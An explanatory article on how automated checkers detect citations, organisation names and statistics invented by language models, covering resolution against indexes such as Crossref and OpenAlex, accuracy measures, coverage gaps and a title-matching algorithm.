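# Checking Generated Text Against Approved Sources: Citations, Names and Statistics

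## What is checked, and how often language models invent it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes invent details, for example a journal article that nobody wrote or a percentage that appears in no dataset. Automated checkers look for these by comparing each detail with an approved source list, a set of records treated as authoritative. For publications, the list is usually a bibliographic index such as Crossref or OpenAlex. It may be a company register for organisations, a package registry for software or an official dataset for figures, and some checkers use an in-house list. An unsupported claim is a factual statement for which no approved source gives evidence, though it may still be true.

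The following paragraph is an illustration in which every name and number is fictitious:

> Household food waste in Britain fell by 23% between 2015 and 2022 (Marlow and Teague, 2023, "Shopping lists and the kitchen bin", *Journal of Household Provisioning*). The Northmoor Food Institute credits part of the fall to LarderLog, an app that tracks what is in the fridge.

A checker would look up four things here. It would search a bibliographic index for the article's title and compare the title, authors and year of any record it found with those in the citation. If the citation included a DOI, a code that should point to exactly one publication, it would look that up too. It would search company and charity registers for the Northmoor Food Institute, and an app store or trade mark register for LarderLog. The 23% would take more work, because the checker would have to find an official series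 on household food waste, settle whether "Britain" includes Northern Ireland, read off the values for 2015 and 2022, and calculate the change.

Four questions are in play, and they are easy to run together:

1. Does the item exist?
2. Is the record that the checker found the item that the text means?
3. Does the source support the claim?
4. Is the claim true?

Resolution means finding the one record on an approved source list that a citation, name or number refers to. It answers only the first two questions.

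A name or title matches the wrong record more often than one might expect. A register might list a Northmoor Food Institute Ltd that is actually a dormant catering firm. A feature in *Nature* (2026) describes how the researcher Guillaume Cabanac came across a citation whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. The citation gave *Nature* as the journal, but he had never formally published the preprint, and the citation's DOI did not lead to it. A checker that searched loosely on the title could well have found the preprint and reported a match, although the cited publication does not exist.

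The third question depends on what the source contains. If Marlow and Teague were real and had studied forty families in one town, the reference would resolve but give no evidence about Britain, so a separate support check is necessary. Whether the claim is true is another question, since food waste could have fallen by 23% even though the article is fictitious, and a real article can report a wrong number. Statistics blur these boundaries somewhat, because the official dataset is both the record that the checker looks for and the best available evidence for the claim. Finding the right series is resolution, and comparing the 23% with the values in it is a support check.

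### Outcomes and measures of accuracy

Each item gets one of three results. It is *matched* if the checker finds a record it accepts as that item, *unresolved* if the search ran but the checker accepted no record, and *not checked* if the search failed or never ran.

Careless reporting confuses a search that found no match with a search that never ran. In *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn describe Hallucinator, a reference checker that they built and used as programme chairs of two computer science conferences. Their figures for one sample run show zero matches in both OpenAlex and the ACL Anthology, a library of computational linguistics papers. Hallucinator had sent 700 queries to the ACL Anthology, so the zero there is evidence about the references (presumably few were to papers in computational linguistics). It had sent none to OpenAlex, which was down on the day of the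 deadline, so that zero reflects only the outage.

Even a search that ran properly and found nothing does not prove fabrication, because every approved source list has coverage gaps (real items it does not contain). A checker therefore produces a flag, which is a report that an item may be fabricated or unsupported. The table gives hypothetical counts for a checker that has processed 1,000 references.

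| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty references | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real, correct references | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of items that are faulty before any check, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of faulty items that the checker flags, 90 in 100, or 90%. The 45 real references in the flagged column are false positives, and the false-positive rate is their share of all real references, 45 in 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, 90 in 135, or 67%. Items that the checker could not look up belong in none of these cells and should be counted separately.

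Recall and the false-positive rate describe how the checker treats faulty and real items respectively. Precision depends on the base rate too. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If only 1% of references were faulty, the same checker, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would have a precision of about 15%, so about 85% of its flags would be false alarms. To interpret a flag, readers therefore need a rough idea of how common invented items are in the text being checked.

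### Why models invent references

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain invented references as a direct result of this process. A model that doesn't look anything up combines elements that often occur together in a field's literature, such as a well-known author's surname, a prestigious conference and a title in the right vocabulary. References follow a rigid template, so the result has the correct form whether or not the paper exists. Training on text also gives a model much more practice at completing references than at stopping to report that it has none.

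People got references wrong long before language models existed. Xu and colleagues cite older research on misspelt author names, wrong years and even non-existent sources, and on authors who copied references from other papers without opening the originals. Those errors mostly came from carelessness. A language model can produce a complete, tidy reference to a work that never existed, and can do so dozens of times in one document.

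In Stringhini and Blackburn's experience, a model will most likely invent a reference when the question is very narrow and concerns a study that may or may not exist. They asked Meta's Llama 4 for a paper on how common cybercrime victimisation is in the United States and the United Kingdom, and it supplied a 2007 literature review that they list as non-existent. When they asked ChatGPT 5.2 for the related-work section of a paper on memory corruption in smart refrigerators, it wrote one that cited several papers that do not exist. A narrower request is less likely to match a real paper, but a matching title is no harder for the model to write.

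In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot generate a total of 36 academic-style documents under prompts that differed in how strictly they required citations. They then checked the references against Crossref, OpenAlex and the preprint server arXiv. Stricter requirements went with higher rates of invalid or inconsistent references, while looser prompts more often led to unsupported content. The sample is small, and "inconsistent" includes real papers cited with wrong details, so the result is better evidence of the direction of the relationship than of its size.

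### How often they do it

For GhostCite, the largest benchmark, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science and collected 375,440, an average of 722 per model in each field. The share they classed as invented ranged from 14.23% for the best model to 94.93% for the worst.

They counted a reference as invented if their software found no title, in bibliographic databases or on the web, that scored above 0.9 for similarity to the reference's title, where 1 means identical. By this test, 50.3% of the references that the models generated were counted as invented, compared with 0.4% of references taken from real papers. Gaps in the databases can therefore explain only a little of the total, at least in computer science, which has unusually good indexes. The true share of faulty references was probably higher than the published one, because a reference that joins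 a real title to the wrong authors passes this test.

GhostCite's rates are best read as rates for recall from memory, because Xu and colleagues describe systems that do not look references up. Without web search, the result depends on how much of the literature the model has retained and whether it declines to answer when it has retained nothing. A model with web search can copy a reference from a page, so the result depends on whether it runs a search, finds a suitable paper and copies the details correctly. Failures should then shift from papers that do not exist towards real papers with wrong details, or real papers that do not support the sentence they are attached to. A test that counts only non-existent papers will show the drop in invented references but not the rise in these other errors.

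Web search did not stop language models from inventing citations outright, at least at first. *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025) reports that invented citations persisted in a spring 2025 test, which covered topics across economics and included GPT-4o with web search switched on.

In a small trial in early 2026, Stringhini and Blackburn told two coding agents, which are models that can run programs and use tools over many steps, to each write an entire survey paper on the abuse of online social networks. The agents were OpenAI's Codex 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.5, and both of their papers contained several hallucinated references. For example, Codex cited a paper on Twitter spammers that does not exist, and Claude attributed a real paper on malicious web links to seven people who had not written it. One paper from each agent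 is too little to establish a rate or to rank the two.

A user can also ask an agent to check its own references. An agent that resolves each reference by looking it up in an index can catch the same errors as any other checker using that index. But if it only rereads its list, it has no new information about which papers exist and may replace one invented reference with another.

On 28 November 2026, Retraction Watch ran a headline on *Weekend reads* (2026), its weekly round-up on research integrity, saying that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". The best recent evidence for that view is *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), published at the start of that month. Queen and Zou repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, including small and open-weight models, released between July 2024 and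 September 2026. In one of the original tests, Walters and Wilder (2023) asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a citation, but some other models still did.

Queen and Zou class the finding as "expired". They fit a trend line to the size of the effect across model release dates, and call a finding expired if the line is at or below a fifth of the original effect on 30 September 2026. If the effect is simply the share of fake citations, originally 55%, the threshold is 11%. The label is therefore a weaker claim than the headline implies, and individual models could still invent references freely. The leading models appear to be far below the threshold. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*,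 a commentary published a day after the study under the same title, reads the results as putting the current frontier "at or approaching zero".

This large change over three years is probably real, but it was measured on only one kind of request. A short literature review is about the easiest way to ask for references, because the model can choose works it knows well. The narrow questions on which Llama 4 and ChatGPT 5.2 made errors don't allow that choice. Queen and Zou themselves class hallucination in niche subjects as weakened rather than expired, which is some reason for caution.

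Older and higher rates will stay in circulation for some time, because research on language models is published slowly. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that compared models and finds that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. The share of publications dealing with models at least a year old rose from 15.8% in 2023 to 68.7% (503 of 732) in 2026. Most of the findings that Queen and Zou revisited had faded or failed within 15 months of publication, a period that begins only after this initial delay. Turner gives the example of OpenScholar, a system for searching and summarising scientific literature. The case for it rested partly on its having fewer hallucinated citations than GPT-4o, which had long been superseded by then. Anyone who needs a base rate for a checker would do better to sample the output of the model in use than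 to take a figure from the literature.

Even a low rate of invented references can affect many documents. At 1%, a list of 40 references has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one invented reference if the errors are independent. Often they are not, and Stringhini and Blackburn repeatedly saw submissions in which every reference in one or more paragraphs was invented. For a given error rate, such clustering means that fewer documents contain invented references, but each contains more of them. The share of invented references is much smaller in published papers than in raw model output, but Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 non-existent citations in 2025 alone.

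There is little evidence on the other items in the food-waste paragraph. Among names, researchers have most directly tested those of software packages, which a model may tell a programmer to install although no registry lists them. Queen and Zou found that this problem has lessened in newer models but persists. The figures for citations are a poor guide to how often models invent organisations or statistics, because a model that has learned to search before it cites a paper may still write a percentage from memory, and a percentage has no title or author list that could reveal it as invented.

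## Approved source lists and what they leave out

A failed search means little unless the list would have contained the item if it were real. How likely that is depends on who can add entries, what an entry shows about the item, and how often the list's maintainers update it. Lists differ a great deal in these respects, but checkers often query several at once as if they were interchangeable.

### Registries, indexes and curated lists

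Crossref is a non-profit registry of DOIs. Publishers deposit the title, authors, date and other details of each work, and Borrego and Urbano (2025) point out in *OpenAlex*, a review of the index of that name, that Crossref does not clean or correct what it receives. An entry is strong evidence that a work exists, but weaker evidence that its details are right. The registry is only as current as the latest deposits, and works whose publishers never deposit anything will not appear. Company registers similarly rely on details that companies file themselves.

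OpenAlex is an aggregated index that a non-profit organisation launched in 2022. Its software merges records from Crossref, DataCite (another DOI registry, used largely for datasets), Microsoft Academic Graph (a discontinued index) and other sources. In November 2025 it held 271.3 million works, and users could add another 192 million records of lower quality. An entry shows only that some upstream source had a record of the item. The item may not be a publication in the usual sense, since the main index includes more than 1.7 million library guides. Corrections can be slow. Borrego and Urbano mention a request from late August 2025 that was still open at the end of November.

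Semantic Scholar is also an aggregated index. Google Scholar indexes the full text of articles, books, reports and theses its software finds on the web, so it covers far more than the others but with less control over quality. It also creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Stringhini and Blackburn could not connect Hallucinator to Google Scholar because Google blocks automated queries, so the tool gives users a link to search by hand.

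People decide on each entry in a curated list. Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* list rates newspapers, websites and other outlets, not individual works. An outlet normally gets an entry after editors have held at least two significant discussions of its reliability, or one formal request for comment. The ratings run from "generally reliable" to "deprecated" and "blacklisted", so a checker that treated every listed outlet as approved would accept some that Wikipedia's editors have all but banned. A July 2022 version rates arXiv "generally unreliable" because its papers are self-published, with an exception for established experts. The list marks a rating as stale if the outlet has not come up on the editors' noticeboard for four calendar years, but editors normally still apply it.

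Drug companies keep curated lists of claims. PromoMats, Veeva's software for managing promotional material, stores each claim with a product, a country and the exact wording to look for, and links it to supporting documents. It uses only claims with the status "PreLaunch" or "Approved", and ignores approved claims that have no references. If a brochure contains the exact wording, the software by default links it to the claim without review. A person accepts or rejects near matches, such as those with different punctuation or a synonym. An approved entry means that the company has cleared that wording for that product in that country, so a claim cleared for one country may be missing from another's list.

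### From "not on the list" to "invented"

People who treat a missing entry as proof of invention are relying on an argument like this:

1. Every real item of this kind has an entry on the list.
2. If the item had an entry, the search would have found it.
3. The search ran and found nothing.
4. Therefore the item does not exist.

The argument is valid, and a log can show that the search was run. It is much harder to show that the list is complete and that the search would have found the entry if it were on the list.

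In database theory, a closed-world reading treats anything missing from a database as false. People read railway timetables this way, so if a timetable shows no train at 9.15, they conclude that none is scheduled then. An open-world reading leaves the matter undecided, as with a person who is not in one's address book. Wikipedia's list of perennial sources is meant to be read in the second way. An outlet may be absent because it is so good that nobody has questioned it, because it covers a niche topic, or because it is too poor to have been worth discussing.

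Some lists are complete by definition. A claims library defines which wordings a company has approved, so a sentence that is not in it is unapproved, even if it is true. A package registry is also a complete list of the software that programmers can install from it. Bibliographic indexes, however, are records of what others have published, and they always miss some of it.

A missing entry in such an index is still some evidence. Suppose that the index contains a share *c* of real items of the relevant kind, and that the search finds an existing entry with probability *s*. A real item then goes unresolved with probability 1 − *cs*, which is the false-positive rate if the checker flags every unresolved item. If invented items never match anything, a failed search multiplies the odds that the item is invented by

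1 / (1 − *cs*).

If an approved list covers 97% of real references and a search finds listed references 98% of the time, failing to find a reference multiplies the odds that it was invented by about 20. A 1% chance before the search becomes about 17%. If the list covers only 24%, failing to find the reference multiplies the odds by only 1.3 even when the search is perfect, and the chance rises from 1% to 1.3%.

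Checkers can do better by checking only items for which they have a nearly complete list. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, looked for invented references in 17,842 papers from conferences on natural language processing. They tested only references whose text mentioned arXiv or one of the field's main conferences, because arXiv and the ACL Anthology hold the papers in question. If a reference gives a paper's venue as ACL 2024 and the Anthology has no such paper, the paper is unlikely to be real but missing from the list. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, includes a similar case. A title about language models and motivation in programming courses could not be found online or in the proceedings of the conference concerned, SIGCSE 2025.

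A nearly complete list does not help if the search is poor. Sakai and colleagues found 2,950 papers with at least one reference that matched nothing, but confirmed by hand that only 295 of them contained an invented reference. They attributed many of the other cases to errors in reading the PDFs and to a crude letter-by-letter comparison of titles. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed 30 of 464 candidates. Both papers counted only clear cases, so some of the remaining candidates may be invented too.

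*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Yin and colleagues, gives a better idea of how much the search matters. In their audit of 111 million references, a first pass through Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex left 4.9% unmatched. Removing text that was not an academic reference cut this to 2.33%, and extracting the titles again more carefully cut it to 1.54%, all before they searched another database. At least two-thirds of the apparent gaps were therefore not missing works. Zhao and colleagues do not call any individual reference in the remainder invented. The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022, and they attribute only the rise above that level to language models.

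PromoMats suggests no near matches for images or for text after a document's 50,000th character, so that text counts as "not checked" for near matches. A claim near the end of a long document can therefore go unlinked even though the library contains almost the same words.

### Measured gaps

The best-measured gap concerns Chinese. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond openness*, took 1,987 leading Chinese-language journals and compared OpenAlex with Wanfang Data, a large Chinese database. OpenAlex covered 734 of the journals, or 37%. For those 734 it had about 1.5 million articles, against 6.5 million in Wanfang, or 24%. Coverage also varied by discipline:

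| Discipline | Journals in OpenAlex | Share of those journals' articles in OpenAlex |
|---|---|---|
| Biological sciences | 70% | 31% |
| Medicine and health | 64% | 19% |
| Industrial technology | 34% | 27% |
| Economics | 30% | 21% |
| Politics and law | 15% | 18% |
| Literature | 8% | 10% |

The figures for medicine show why it is risky to assume that an article doesn't exist because it is missing from an index that covers its journal. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), the *Nature* feature that describes Cabanac's case, reports on a commercial checker that treats a missing paper as especially problematic if scholarly databases index the journal. That is sensible when the index includes all of the journal's articles. But OpenAlex had less than half of the articles for 91% of the Chinese journals it covered, so a checker that relied on OpenAlex alone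 would flag many real articles from those journals. *Nature*'s reporters checked the 100 publications that the commercial tool had rated most suspicious. In 13 cases they could not determine whether all the references were real, partly because some references were to regional journals in languages other than English.

OpenAlex's coverage of the 734 journals also varied by publication year and was highest for articles from 2000 to 2015. More than 94% of the records had already been in Microsoft Academic Graph, and Zhang and colleagues find no substantial increase since that index closed in 2021. A real Chinese article from 2024 is therefore more likely to be missing than one from 2010.

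Part of the measured gap is a search problem. Zhang and colleagues searched for articles by their journal's ISSN (a serial number for periodicals) and missed 192,108 that they could find in OpenAlex by DOI. Only 27% of the Chinese articles in OpenAlex had a DOI, so a checker will usually have to search by title. Even when it finds the record, the details may not match a correct citation. The number of authors was right for only 40% of the articles the team could match to Wanfang, often because OpenAlex listed only the first author. A checker that requires the authors to match would flag many of these papers even though they are on its list. OpenAlex also labelled 92% of the articles as English, an error that its staff have since reduced.

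Crossref's gaps are less well measured, but at least one results from how DOIs are registered. Crossref is one of 12 DOI agencies worldwide, and Chinese-language journals can use two Chinese ones, so a genuine Chinese DOI may be missing from Crossref. Neither Chinese agency offers open access to its records as Crossref does. Many Chinese journals also assign a DOI at publication but activate it only later, so a real article's DOI does not work at first.

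OpenAlex does much better elsewhere. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) reports that OpenAlex has 2.4% fewer papers from top-tier journals than Scopus, a commercial index, in computer science and 2.3% fewer in materials science. The two indexes can hold different papers even when their totals are similar, so these figures are only a rough guide to the chance that a given paper is missing. Borrego and Urbano cite a more direct test, in which OpenAlex had 93% of the work that three other databases listed for a French engineering school. OpenAlex also covers African publications more fully than Scopus or Web of Science, the other large commercial index, according to research reviewed in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025). *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies*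 (2025) cites a similar finding for open-access journals, which OpenAlex also covers more evenly around the world.

There is much less evidence on books, theses, reports and datasets. Stringhini and Blackburn say that technical reports are often in none of the databases they use, and that no online index lists the papers of certain publishers in law and the social sciences. Their test on machine-learning papers found ten real items that were missing from every source, including old papers and datasets. OpenAlex leaves out patents, and many theses and datasets are probably among its 192 million lower-quality records, which a checker searches only if it is set to include them. These findings don't give a coverage rate, so someone whose checker flags a government report has almost no data on how often checkers fail to find real ones.

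### What each added database contributes

Most checkers query several indexes to narrow these gaps. Stringhini and Blackburn published the following counts for one run of Hallucinator. DBLP indexes computer science publications, PubMed and Europe PMC index biomedical ones, and SearxNG searches the web.

| Source | Queries | Matches | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 2,641 | 1,941 | 73% |
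| ACL Anthology | 700 | 0 | 0% |
| arXiv | 661 | 83 | 13% |
| Europe PMC | 578 | 84 | 15% |
| Crossref | 474 | 158 | 33% |
| PubMed | 474 | 19 | 4% |
| Semantic Scholar | 345 | 104 | 30% |
| SearxNG (web) | 169 | 66 | 39% |
| OpenAlex | 0 | 0 | not checked (down that day) |

Stringhini and Blackburn do not give the order of the lookups, but the counts suggest that Hallucinator generally passed a reference on only if earlier sources had failed to match it. DBLP left 700 references unmatched, and the ACL Anthology received 700 queries. ArXiv left 578, and Europe PMC received 578. If Hallucinator worked this way, the last column does not measure coverage for any source after DBLP, because each received only the remaining references. The zero for the ACL Anthology probably means that DBLP, which also lists computational linguistics papers, had already matched the references that the Anthology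 could have matched.

DBLP supplied most of the matches, the other indexes added 448, and web search added 66. Some of those 66 might have been in OpenAlex, whose contribution is unknown. The sources would also rank differently in another field. The number of queries fits the test on machine-learning papers, for which DBLP is an obvious first choice, but DBLP would be nearly useless for a paper on medieval history.

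Running a second checker may add less than expected. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares five tools, four of which query Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. The fifth, HalluCiteChecker, uses local copies of the ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP. If all five fail to find a Chinese medical article, that is closer to one failed search than to five, because the tools' source lists share the same gap.

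### False entries and weaker sources

Lists can also contain works that do not exist. Stringhini and Blackburn found that some invented references had entries in Google Scholar. These entries seemed to have no PDFs, and the papers that cited them were AI-generated and had reached Google Scholar through arXiv. Sakai and colleagues give the example of a supposed ACL 2024 paper on "distraction-based attack prompts". Google Scholar lists it and other papers cite it, but it is not among that conference's papers, and Sakai and colleagues could find no paper with a similar title by the same authors.

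Google Scholar can list works that don't exist because it builds entries from reference lists. An author includes an invented reference in a paper, Google Scholar indexes the paper and creates an entry for the cited work, and the next person to look it up finds a record. Zhao and colleagues measured how often references that match no real publication appear in Google Scholar as works that other papers cite. The rate has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections of papers they audited. Entries with citations from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are much less likely to be for invented works, although people made up references then too.

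More often, a real work has an incorrect record. Semantic Scholar dropped the last three words of the title "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural language generation tasks". Its record for a 2019 OpenAI report on safe exploration omits the first author, Alex Ray, and an incorrect arXiv identifier for the same report has spread to hundreds of later citations. A checker that relies on such records may flag a correct citation and pass one that copies the mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAlex had merged two unrelated journals because both advertised the same ISSN, and they suspect that some journals registered abroad use the ISSNs of Chinese journals.

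Some false metadata is deliberate. Borrego and Urbano describe a 2024 study in which Besançon and colleagues examined "sneaked" references, which a publisher deposits with Crossref although they do not appear in the article. In three journals from one publisher, at least 9% of the references were sneaked, and they passed from Crossref into other databases. A sneaked reference may cite a real work, but it weakens any check that treats citations from other papers as proof that a work exists. Attacks on package registries are more direct, because anyone can register a package name that models tend to invent.

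A list may include entries taken from the text it is meant to check. Veeva's Claims Agent, a language model, looks for promotional claims in a document, however they are worded. When it finds a variation on an approved claim, it creates a record for the new wording. A company can set PromoMats to approve these records automatically once the document has final approval, provided they pass preset checks. The new wording then counts as approved in other documents too, although reviewers may have seen it only as part of the original document, without judging whether it was suitable for general use.

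Gaps in a list cause false positives, and false entries let invented items through, which lowers recall. Adding a broader but weaker source usually reduces false positives but lets more invented items through. Zhao and colleagues accept a reference if Google Scholar shows a clearly matching record, or if several papers cite a work with the same title. This rule accepts real works that the other indexes lack, but it must also accept some invented ones that have been copied from paper to paper. That trade-off is reasonable for an audit that aims at a conservative total, but harder to justify for a journal editor with a single suspicious reference, especially one to a recent work.

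General web search is weaker still. It can find reports, datasets and software manuals that no bibliographic index holds, but it can also find a page that repeats the invented reference. Hallucinator labels web matches "found on the Web" to separate them from matches in an academic database. The label helps only if someone then opens the page and looks for the work itself.

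## How a scholarly reference is resolved, step by step

Suppose that a manuscript's reference list contains the following entry, along with the paper's correct DOI:

> Peñalba et al. (2014). Sequence capture using PCR-generated probes. *Molecular Ecology Resources* 14: 1000.

The paper exists, but the entry omits its subtitle, "a cost-effective method of targeted high-throughput sequencing for nonmodel organisms". To resolve the entry, a checker has to extract it from the document, split it into fields, look up the DOI, search for the title if necessary, score the records it finds, compare the authors and reach a verdict. The missing subtitle can make this process fail, even though a reader would hardly notice it.

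### Extracting the entry

A PDF records where characters sit on a page, but not where one reference ends and the next begins. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a tool that uses simple rules to find the reference section, split it into entries and rejoin any that run over a line or page break. A small neural network then assigns each part of an entry one of 18 labels, such as author, title, journal or date. In the example, it would have to label "probes" as the end of the title and "Molecular" as the start of the journal name.

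Stringhini and Blackburn tried existing PDF tools for Hallucinator, found none that extracted references reliably, and added their own rules for 20 reference formats. To improve the rules, they had a coding agent compare the fields that Hallucinator extracted from new arXiv papers with those in the papers' bibliography files.

When a paper's LaTeX source files are available, they are a better starting point than the PDF, because errors in reading PDFs can make real references look invented. The reference entries in these files are already separate, and some files also label the fields. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) extracted 9,281 references from the LaTeX source files of 50 survey papers on language models on arXiv.

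The checker also has to identify exactly where the DOI ends. İlter's rule ends a DOI at any space, comma, brace, quotation mark or backslash, and removes any "URL" or "http" attached to the end. It rejects a DOI with fewer than three characters after the slash as incomplete. Without these precautions, a checker may look up a DOI with the next word attached and report that the DOI does not exist.

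### Crossref's earlier work on matching

Publishers deposit reference lists with Crossref, often without DOIs, so Crossref has to match each reference to a record. Its older method split the reference into fields and compared them with the fields of its records. Crossref's *Matchmaker, matchmaker, make me a match*, from November 2018, describes a simpler method, which sends the whole reference to a search engine and accepts the top result if its relevance score is high enough. A more careful version checks several of the top results to see whether details such as each record's year, volume, pages and first author's surname appear in the reference.

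Crossref's *Reference matching for real this time* compares these methods on 2,000 real references. Precision is the share of a method's matches that were correct, and recall is the share of the true matches that the method found.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Split into fields and compare | 99.0% | 86.9% |
| Search, fixed threshold | 86.9% | 81.9% |
| Search, threshold adjusted for the reference's length | 77.1% | 91.2% |
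| Search, then check details | 98.1% | 94.6% |

Search engines usually put the right record near the top, but the first result is too often a similar paper. Newer checkers that query online indexes therefore also use search only to find candidates, and compare the details separately.

About 40% of the references in this test (806 of 2,000) had no record in Crossref. The best method correctly left 791 of these unmatched, but it also failed to match 58 references that had records. A checker that flagged every unmatched reference would have flagged 849, or 42%, even though these references came from ordinary publications deposited years before ChatGPT. The sample was harder to match than a typical reference list because it excluded references for which the publisher had supplied a DOI.

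Crossref's matcher could also be lenient, because it was built on the assumption that the author meant a real work. Crossref's *What if I told you that bibliographic references can be structured*, from July 2019, uses the Peñalba paper as an example. The matcher found it even though Crossref's record lacked the volume and page numbers. It also matched a reference that gave a page number as "533" where the record had "S33". This leniency suits a service that links papers, but it also makes an invented reference more likely to match a real paper.

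Many references contain no title to search for. Publishers had deposited some references with Crossref as separate fields and without a DOI, and 76% of these lacked the article's title. Some citation styles in chemistry and physics also leave it out. Crossref's methods can use the volume and page number instead, but a checker that relies on titles cannot resolve such references. Tkaczyk (2022) reports in *Everything you wish you didn’t have to know about metadata matching* that the share of citations deposited with DOIs was not increasing, so the problem is not going away.

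### İlter's algorithm

İlter's algorithm is one of the few that an author has published in full. It scores the similarity of two titles from 0 to 100, and treats 85 or more as a match and anything from 50 up to 85 as a partial match. For each reference, it takes these steps:

1. If the reference has a DOI, look it up in the DOI system.
   - If the DOI exists, score its registered title against the cited title. At 85 or above, return *verified* and stop. Below 50, record an identifier mismatch.
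   - If the DOI does not exist, record an identifier failure.
2. If the reference has an arXiv identifier, score the cited title against the paper's latest title and the title of its first version, and keep the higher score. At 85 or above, stop. Return *metadata error* if step 1 recorded a problem, and *verified* if it did not.
3. Search Crossref for the full citation and OpenAlex for the title, and keep the best score. At 85 or above, stop and return *metadata error* or *verified*, as in step 2.
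4. Otherwise, return the first of these outcomes that applies:
   - *identifier mismatch*, if step 1 recorded one
   - *grey literature*, if the reference is to a web page, software or a dataset
   - *partial match*, if the best score is at least 50
   - *not checked*, if any lookup failed
   - *not found*

The lookup in step 1 covers every registration agency, so it can confirm a Chinese DOI that is missing from Crossref. Comparing the registered title with the cited one catches a DOI that works but belongs to another paper. Step 2 includes the first version's title because authors sometimes rename a preprint, and arXiv's query service returns only the latest title.

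If a DOI does not exist, the algorithm still searches for the title, because the paper may be real. For example, the Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher, displays some identifiers beginning 10.5555 as though they were DOIs. They are not registered and never resolve, but an author may copy one when citing a real paper.

İlter reports these results from the first pass:

| Outcome | Counts as | References |
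|---|---|---|
| Verified | matched | 8,645 |
| Metadata error | matched | 41 |
| Partial match | unresolved | 277 |
| Not found | unresolved | 37 |
| Identifier mismatch | unresolved | 12 |
| Grey literature | not assessed | 261 |
| Not checked | not checked | 8 |

The first pass therefore verified about 93% of the references and left 326 unresolved.

The order of the outcomes in step 4 makes the distinction between "unresolved" and "not checked" slightly less clear. If OpenAlex is down and the best Crossref result scores 60, the algorithm returns a partial match, even though OpenAlex might have held the exact paper. The last row therefore includes only the eight references for which a lookup failed and no other result reached 50, or which had too little text to search. More references could have had at least one failed lookup.

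### Scoring a title

The scores come from the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Turning "retrospective" into "prospective" takes at least three edits, for example deleting the first two letters and replacing the *t* with a *p*.

A program can find the distance by working through the two strings from the beginning. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* characters of string *a* and the first *j* characters of string *b*. Then *D*(*i*, 0) = *i*, *D*(0, *j*) = *j*, and otherwise

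*D*(*i*, *j*) = min[*D*(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, *D*(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *k*],

where *k* is 0 if the two characters at positions *i* and *j* are the same and 1 if they differ. The three terms correspond to a deletion, an insertion, and a substitution or match.

Three edits matter more in a short title than in a long one, so checkers adjust for length. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, gives the usual formula for normalised similarity:

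similarity(*a*, *b*) = 1 − lev(*a*, *b*) / max(|*a*|, |*b*|),

where lev is the Levenshtein distance and |*a*| is the length of *a*. CheckIfExist, the tool that the paper describes, first converts both titles to lower case and removes everything except letters and digits. Some software libraries compute a "Levenshtein ratio" differently, by counting a substitution as two edits and dividing by the combined length, so a threshold of 0.9 is not equally strict in every tool.

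A citation can have the wrong key word in its title and still pass a similarity check. One of the papers in Crossref's tests is "Stable and fast update rules for independent vector analysis based on auxiliary function technique". Suppose a citation has "component" in place of "vector". Independent component analysis is a different technique, so the citation describes a different paper. The change takes eight edits, and the longer title has 88 letters without spaces. The similarity is 1 − 8/88, or about 91%, which is a match at İlter's threshold of 85% and even at 90%.

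Dropping the subtitle shortens the Peñalba title from 112 letters to 38. Turning the full title into the short one takes 74 deletions, so the similarity is 1 − 74/112, or about 34%, which is too low even for a partial match. If the DOI's record contains the full title, step 1 will record an identifier mismatch. Unless a later search finds a record without the subtitle, the algorithm will then return *identifier mismatch* for a real paper with a correct title and DOI.

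No single threshold can fix both cases, because the wrong paper scores 91% and the right one 34%. İlter therefore added safeguards after looking at a pilot sample. The first requires every word of five or more letters in the cited title, apart from common function words, to have a close counterpart in the record's title. Nothing in the record resembles "component", so the algorithm rejects the match.

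The second safeguard handles subtitles by splitting titles at colons and question marks and comparing each title with the segments of the other. The shortened Peñalba title is identical to the first segment of the full one, so the reference is verified in step 1. A segment must contain at least three substantive words, which prevents matches on segments like "A review". A third safeguard compares the record with the cited title alone whenever the title can be extracted. Without this restriction, a conference name in the citation might match the record for a whole volume of proceedings.

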